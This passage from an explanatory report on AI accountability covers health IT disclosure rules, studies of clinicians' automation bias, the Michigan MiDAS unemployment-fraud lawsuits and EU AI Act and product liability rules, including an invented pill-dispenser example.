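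HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to read the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The attributes also covered unsuitable uses of the tool and whether it used data on patients' demographics or social circumstances. In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

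Source attributes describe a tool in general, while a provenance record describes one output. A doctor who looked up LabReader's attributes might learn that it was unreliable on scanned documents, but not that it had produced Mr Walsh's result. The attributes would be more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy LabReader.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes requirement and the duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, both effective 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied on developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the source attribute information. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

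The claim about clinicians is plausible, though it comes from companies that bore the cost of compliance, and it is an incomplete argument for removal. Nonalgorithmic points out that some commenters on the proposal said the main readers were hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams. A figure for how often doctors open a page during care doesn't cover those teams' use. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, and hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI by themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

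Makers may continue to supply the information, and a hospital can demand it in a contract. A large hospital group could probably get it, but a small clinic would have as little bargaining power as a small customer of a model provider. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software, but many tools inside record systems fall outside its review. Federal rules against discrimination in patient care still apply. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, although it has not said whether it would restore any duty to disclose.

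HTI-5 still requires certified software to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which apply rules from sources such as clinical guidelines. This kind of record would help with the feedback problem, but the requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, the ones whose effects on the record Vaid wanted hospitals to track.

### What clinicians do with the extra information

Even a complete provenance record helps a patient only if someone uses it well. Controlled studies have tested the related question of whether clinicians make better decisions when an AI system explains its output.

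The most informative of these studies appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also got an explanation that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

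| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations for the biased models highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so an alert reader had the evidence to reject the prediction, but most readers did not use it. This is *automation bias*, in which people defer to a machine even when their own judgement would have been right. The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost with the biased models, and this could have been chance.

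People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has affected them. In a 2023 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Sometimes the doctors saw an AI's suggested dose, either alone or with a list of the factors that had most influenced the suggestion. Seeing the suggestion changed their prescriptions substantially, but adding the list had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to whether their prescriptions changed. Asking hospital staff whether they like a provenance display would therefore reveal little about its effect.

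Too much information can also do harm. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who saw how the model calculated its price were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, seemingly because the extra numbers distracted them from an apartment's obviously unusual features. The participants were not clinicians or professional analysts and had little to lose from a wrong guess, but the result is a reason to test a detailed trace before showing it to a busy doctor.

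In all three studies, each judgement involved the output of only one model. None showed participants that one of a model's inputs had come from another AI system, and there appears to be no controlled study that does. A clinician can easily see that an 8.6% result doesn't match a linked PDF that reads 6.8%, but it is hard to judge from a highlighted X-ray whether a model reasoned well. Provenance might therefore help clinicians catch such mismatches more reliably than explanations helped participants catch the biased models. However, the explanations were already on the participants' screens, while a doctor would have to decide to open the PDF.

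## Proving in court which part of a chain caused the harm

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which private companies had helped to plan and build. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, find them guilty and start collecting their money without any member of staff taking part. The accused had no source document they could open to check the result. Some of them sued, and judges had to decide how far each company and official had caused the harm.

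MiDAS worked largely by fixed rules. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explained that it followed "logic trees", or sequences of if-then choices. Anyone with access to the rules could read them, which isn't true of a neural network, but it was still hard to prove who had caused the harm.

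### From a payroll record to a seized tax refund

The automated process had five stages.

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and others had 14.
3. If no answer came, it found that the claimant had committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
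4. It issued notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a further demand and then had the federal and state tax authorities divert the person's refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. MiDAS also created discrepancies through "income spreading", as the same court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), relying on the claimants' complaint. It divided a person's income for a quarter equally among the weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight weeks. MiDAS records the $6,500 total as $500 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

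Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $362 for each of the 13 weeks, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Identical earnings for 13 weeks suggest that a formula produced the figure, and the court accepted them as evidence of income spreading. Documents that claimants could see rarely contained such clues to the calculation.

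The complaint cited a review of 22,427 automated findings, over 93% of which turned out not to involve fraud. The agency later finished a larger review. According to press reports in 2017, it found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022) put the number of people affected at up to 40,000.

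Claimants could not easily find out why the agency had accused them. According to the complaint, the questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected them or warn them that failing to reply would count as fraud. Two later notices had the same title and form number, but in one the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, and in the other it accused the person of misleading it without giving reasons. Neither notice mentioned that a person with good cause could appeal late. MiDAS posted many of these documents to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits, and mailed others to old addresses.

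The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. It later settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan also banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Who built what

Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued in federal court in March 2017. Federal courts generally can't order a state to pay damages, so the five sued three companies and a number of individuals.

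| Organisation | Its part in the chain |
|---|---|
| The agency | Set the logic trees, approved the forms, ran MiDAS and collected the money |
| FAST Enterprises | Adapted its own software to make MiDAS, trained staff, and agreed to produce templates for letters and questionnaires |
| CSG Government Solutions | Advised the agency on detecting fraud, helped to write the request for bids, and managed the project |
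| SAS Institute | Agreed to supply separate fraud-detection software whose results would feed into MiDAS |

SAS was no longer a defendant by December 2020. FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone was responsible, since it had set the policies and they had only carried out their contracts.

CSG's advice could support either side. CSG recommended income spreading and told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it also recommended a clearer questionnaire, and that MiDAS only suggest decisions for an examiner to review. The agency adopted income spreading and ignored the advice on the questionnaire. However, the request for bids that CSG had helped to write required a system able to decide every kind of issue "without staff intervention". An investigator who had read only the advice would have formed quite a different view of CSG from one who had read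 only the request for bids.

### What the log recorded, and why it mattered little

MiDAS kept an execution trace of each case. For every change of stage, such as from "pending adjudication" to "determination issued", the trace showed either a staff member's name or the word "batch", which meant the program had made the change.

| Claimant | What the log or the testimony indicated |
|---|---|
| Kristen Mendyk | Staff opened the cases; "batch" decided and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. |
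| Khadija Cole | Staff opened the cases; "batch" decided and closed them within seconds |
| Hyon Pak | Staff typed in his old answers and opened the cases; "batch" closed them about four hours later |
| Michelle Davison | Staff made every change but one |
| Patti Jo Cahoo | Staff opened the case; the agency's witness had not seen the log of its stages |

The agency's witness in Mendyk's case testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the witness did not address the word "batch" beside them. The log is better evidence of who or what made the findings than the witness, who was giving an opinion after reading the file.

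FAST and CSG argued that human examiners had decided most of these cases, so automation could not have injured the claimants. The court rejected this argument in December 2020 because the staff had applied the same logic trees as the program. The claimants also complained that they had not received proper notice or a fair hearing, which could have happened whether a person or a program made the finding. The log could show which of the two had taken each step, but the legal question was whether the state had given people a fair chance to respond.

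The evidence was less clear about who had written the questionnaires. This affected the companies' liability because the court considered the questionnaires constitutionally inadequate. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the agency, testified that FAST employees had helped to draft the wording, but two other agency managers testified that no contractor had. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan still regarded the matter as unresolved, more than four years into the case. A version history showing who edited each form might have answered the question.

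FAST also argued that the wording could not have harmed people who said they had never read the forms. The court pointed to login records, which showed that someone had checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. It inferred that the claimants might have seen the forms and forgotten them. That is possible, but a login doesn't show which documents a person opened. The login records have the same weakness as the "verifier" field in the hospital record.

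### Three tests of cause

The claimants had to connect their injury to each defendant separately, and the standard rose as the case went on.

| Test | What the claimants had to show |
|---|---|
| Standing (the right to bring the case at all) | The injury is "fairly traceable" to the defendant: more than speculation, less than but-for cause |
| Cause in fact | But for the defendant's conduct, the harm would not have happened |
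| Proximate cause | The harm was a foreseeable enough result for it to be fair to hold the defendant liable |

Cause in fact is the legal version of the counterfactual test, which is whether the harm would have happened without that part of the chain. Proximate cause limits legal responsibility. Logs and re-runs cannot settle where that limit falls, which requires the kind of judgement the NTSB made about the Tempe crash.

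On standing, the court held that the injuries were fairly traceable to FAST because FAST had built the system. It found CSG "a closer call", since merely advising someone who then chooses to cause harm isn't enough. But CSG had also managed the project on site and monitored the system's performance, which the court considered sufficient.

The companies then asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to rule for them without a trial, which it could do only if no reasonable jury could decide against them. The court refused in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (March 2021). On cause in fact, it reasoned that the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's research, advice and management. This applies the counterfactual test fairly loosely. If CSG had turned down the work, the agency would presumably have hired another consultant, and the court did not consider what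 that consultant would have advised.

On proximate cause, the court held that a client could be expected to follow the advice of an expert it had hired. It found FAST's argument stronger, because FAST may have had little control over the policies. But FAST had promised that its templates would comply with the law, and the court held that a jury could find that the faulty decisions were a foreseeable result of the system FAST had built. The court also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith.

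The court had to read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour, and it ruled only that a jury could find the companies liable, not that they were. It dismissed Pak's claim because he had suffered no constitutional injury. It had also refused to let the others represent everyone accused through MiDAS, leaving four individual cases.

Evidence gathered during the case later weakened the claim against the agency's supervisors. In June 2023, the regional federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that two of them were immune from the suit. The complaint had described a system that cut off benefits without warning, but none of the four plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The state had taken their money months or years after the notices, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The claims against FAST and CSG were still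 pending more than six years after the case began.

The claimants had also sued FAST and SAS under Michigan's product liability law, arguing that the software was defective and had predictably harmed the people it assessed. As the court recounted in 2022, only constitutional claims survived the first round. The claimants therefore had to argue about whether the private companies had acted as part of the state, instead of whether they had sold a defective product.

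### Suing the agency itself

Grant Bauserman and two others took a simpler route and sued the agency in state court. They did not need to show which contractor had built which part, because the agency had made the findings and taken the money. The difficult question was whether a person could claim damages from Michigan for violating the state constitution.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a person could sue the state for damages for violating their rights under the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported a vote of four to three. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes the court's two exceptions, which cover cases where the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right and cases where another branch has provided an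 adequate remedy. The court also held that governmental immunity did not protect the agency. Within three months, the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

Bauserman also took about seven years, but the parties spent that time disputing whether claimants could sue the state and when the time limit for doing so began, not how to divide the blame among contractors. If the agency thought a contractor had supplied a bad system, it could pursue that contractor itself, using contracts and project files that a claimant would struggle to obtain.

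### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to settle in advance what records companies must keep. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, most of these duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are either AI systems with listed uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, or AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products. Under the Act, a system's maker is its *provider* and the organisation using it is the *deployer*.

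| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, what its known risks are and how to collect and interpret its logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help each supplier will give |
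| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation covers most of the listed uses, but only for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It will probably be of little practical use before the duties on those systems begin.

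The logging rule is much less specific than the message headers of Welder's Arc. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems may decide what to record, and nothing requires them to identify the upstream output that each result relied on.

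Article 25 gives the provider a right to information from its direct suppliers, which is more than the small customers of model providers usually have. The right doesn't cover the suppliers' own suppliers, so it extends the accountability horizon by one link at most. The article also exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models, and protects trade secrets. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it becomes the provider. The original provider then has to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

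The Act probably wouldn't have covered MiDAS, even though deciding whether to reclaim public benefits is one of its listed uses. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The fraud-detection software from SAS might have qualified if it had learned patterns from data. In a chain like Michigan's, a component that the Act covers could then feed one that it doesn't.

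European data protection law would fill part of this gap, because its rules on automated decisions don't depend on whether the program learns. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a bank relies heavily on that score to accept or refuse a customer. The customer can therefore demand an explanation from the upstream company. In a 2025 case about another credit assessor, the court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

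### Product liability along the chain

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The revised version treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable. A component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective, provided that the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration or connection. A digital service that the product needs in order to work counts as a component. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

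Under Article 9, once claimants have shown enough to make their claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets while doing so.

Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them, but the court presumes some of these in certain situations.

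| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The defect | The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the product breaks a relevant safety rule, or the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use |
| The causal link | The product is defective, and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the link or both are likely |

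The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. HomeMed sells a device that dispenses tablets at home. A camera program from PillSight identifies the tablets, and an online service from DoseLogic calculates how many to release. A patient, Eva Novak, needs 10 mg a day and has 10 mg tablets. PillSight's program identifies them as 5 mg, with 60% confidence. DoseLogic's service doesn't take the confidence into account, and the device releases two tablets. Novak takes 20 mg and ends up in hospital.

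1. She sues HomeMed, using her hospital records and a count of the remaining tablets to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders HomeMed to disclose its log, which shows the instruction to release two tablets. If HomeMed refuses, the court presumes that the device was defective.
3. Even without the log, the court may treat a double dose as an obvious malfunction and presume the defect. An overdose is typical of that defect, so the court also presumes the link.
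4. HomeMed has to compensate her unless it rebuts the presumptions. It can then try to recover the money from the other two companies.

Novak can win without learning that PillSight exists. It would be much harder if HomeMed were bankrupt. To claim from PillSight, she would have to show that its program was defective and made the device defective. PillSight might reply that a label with 60% confidence was a fair warning, and that HomeMed had designed the device to ignore it. Under the directive, a component's manufacturer isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions that product's manufacturer gave. FAST made a similar argument in Michigan and failed, but that case concerned a breach of constitutional rights, and FAST had built nearly the whole system.

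If complexity makes her case too hard to prove, Novak can ask for the last presumption in the table, but she has to show that a defect in PillSight's program is likely. Suppose tests find that PillSight's program causes 41% of such overdoses and DoseLogic's service causes the other 59%. If "likely" means more probable than not, these figures alone don't support a presumption against PillSight. They might support one against DoseLogic, even in a case where its service worked as designed. The directive doesn't define "likely", so national courts will have to.

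How long companies keep logs could also matter. Under the directive, Novak has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. A company that has lawfully deleted its log has nothing to disclose, so she could not rely on its failure to disclose. She would be better off if the device had never been able to keep a log that the law required. According to the directive's preamble, that counts as breaking a safety rule, so the court would presume a defect.

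### What Europe still leaves to ordinary fault claims

The directive covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a European in Cahoo's position could not use it to recover a wrongly seized tax refund. She could challenge the decision itself or sue someone for fault under national law, but to sue she would usually have to prove both the fault and that it caused her loss.

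The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 27 member states therefore keep their own rules on fault.

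EU member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. The states have little freedom to make the rules stricter or weaker, but their courts may differ over what counts as "excessively difficult" and "likely" until the Court of Justice settles the matter.

### Better records or a lighter burden of proof

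Some researchers believe better records would make these disputes manageable. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take their model from English administrative law, in which judges review how a public body reached a decision. They want organisations to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system and choosing its training data to individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. They call a process with suitable records *reviewable*, and argue that companies should adopt the same approach.

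Cobbe, Lee and Singh object to the attention researchers give to explaining models, because many problems begin elsewhere, for example in the purpose of a system or the assumptions of the people using it. The MiDAS case supports their point. The system's logic trees needed no special explanation, and the disputes were about who had recommended, written and approved what. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer and one of the two supervisors, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. The court could not tell which of two directors he had advised. Cobbe, Lee and Singh call this kind of gap in the record *unwitting opacity*, in which people don't record something because they don't realise anyone will need it.

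They also warn against keeping or disclosing everything, since a mass of irrelevant records can hide the useful ones. This is sensible, but whoever chooses the useful records has to predict the dispute. In 2012 few people at the agency would have expected a court to ask which company's employees had drafted a questionnaire.

Engineers have proposed fuller technical records. *TAIBOM* (2025) extends the software bill of materials to AI, with signed records that run from the training data to the system in use. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes that these bills of materials also cover retrained models, calls to outside services and the decisions of AI agents. In the dispenser case, such records could show which version of PillSight's program was running that day, but not whether HomeMed had told PillSight that it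 would ignore the confidence figure. Evidence of that is more likely to be in an email or a contract.

Others expect many chains to remain opaque whatever the law requires, and would rather relieve the injured person of the burden of proof. An expert group that advised the European Commission proposed in 2019 that if a company fails to log information, or to give reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have proved. The group also proposed a rule for companies that jointly supply the parts of one technical and commercial unit, such as a burglar alarm connected to another firm's smart-home system. All the companies would be liable if the victim can show that at least one part caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but not which part. The EU's consumer organisation, BEUC, wanted the revised directive to go further than it did and reverse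 the burden of proof.

The proposal about joint suppliers would have helped Novak if HomeMed were bankrupt, because she could have claimed from PillSight or DoseLogic without proving which had failed. The directive as adopted lets her claim the full amount from any liable company, but she first has to prove that the company is liable or obtain a presumption that it is.

Industry associations argued during the negotiations that the presumptions nearly reverse the burden of proof. They said courts might apply an exception meant for hard cases to ordinary ones, because almost all modern software is technically complex. They also feared that competitors would use disclosure to obtain trade secrets, and that the uncertainty would raise insurance costs and discourage new products, especially from small firms.

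The directive answers some of these objections. A claimant can't rely on complexity alone but must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the company can then present evidence against it. Courts can restrict who sees confidential documents. A small software supplier can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't recover compensation from the supplier, but the supplier may not be able to insist on such a term. The worry about insurance is harder to assess because no court has yet applied the new rules.

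It is also fair to object that a presumption can make one company pay for another's mistake. HomeMed might compensate Novak for an error that began with PillSight. Defenders of the presumptions reply that somebody innocent bears the loss in any case, and that HomeMed, unlike Novak, chose its suppliers, could have demanded records from them and can sue them afterwards. This reply is convincing for a manufacturer with bargaining power. It is weaker for a small firm that builds on a large provider's model under a standard contract, because that contract may give the firm neither the records nor the right to recover its money.

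The two approaches conflict less than people in the debate suggest, because a presumption gives companies a reason to keep records. If PillSight had saved the photograph of the tablets and its program's output, it could show a court exactly what it had told DoseLogic. Without those records, it could defend itself only with its general error rate. But a company that expects its records to show it was at fault may prefer to delete them as soon as the six months are over. The 2019 group's proposal would have discouraged this, provided that the duty to keep the log lasted as long as the right to sue.
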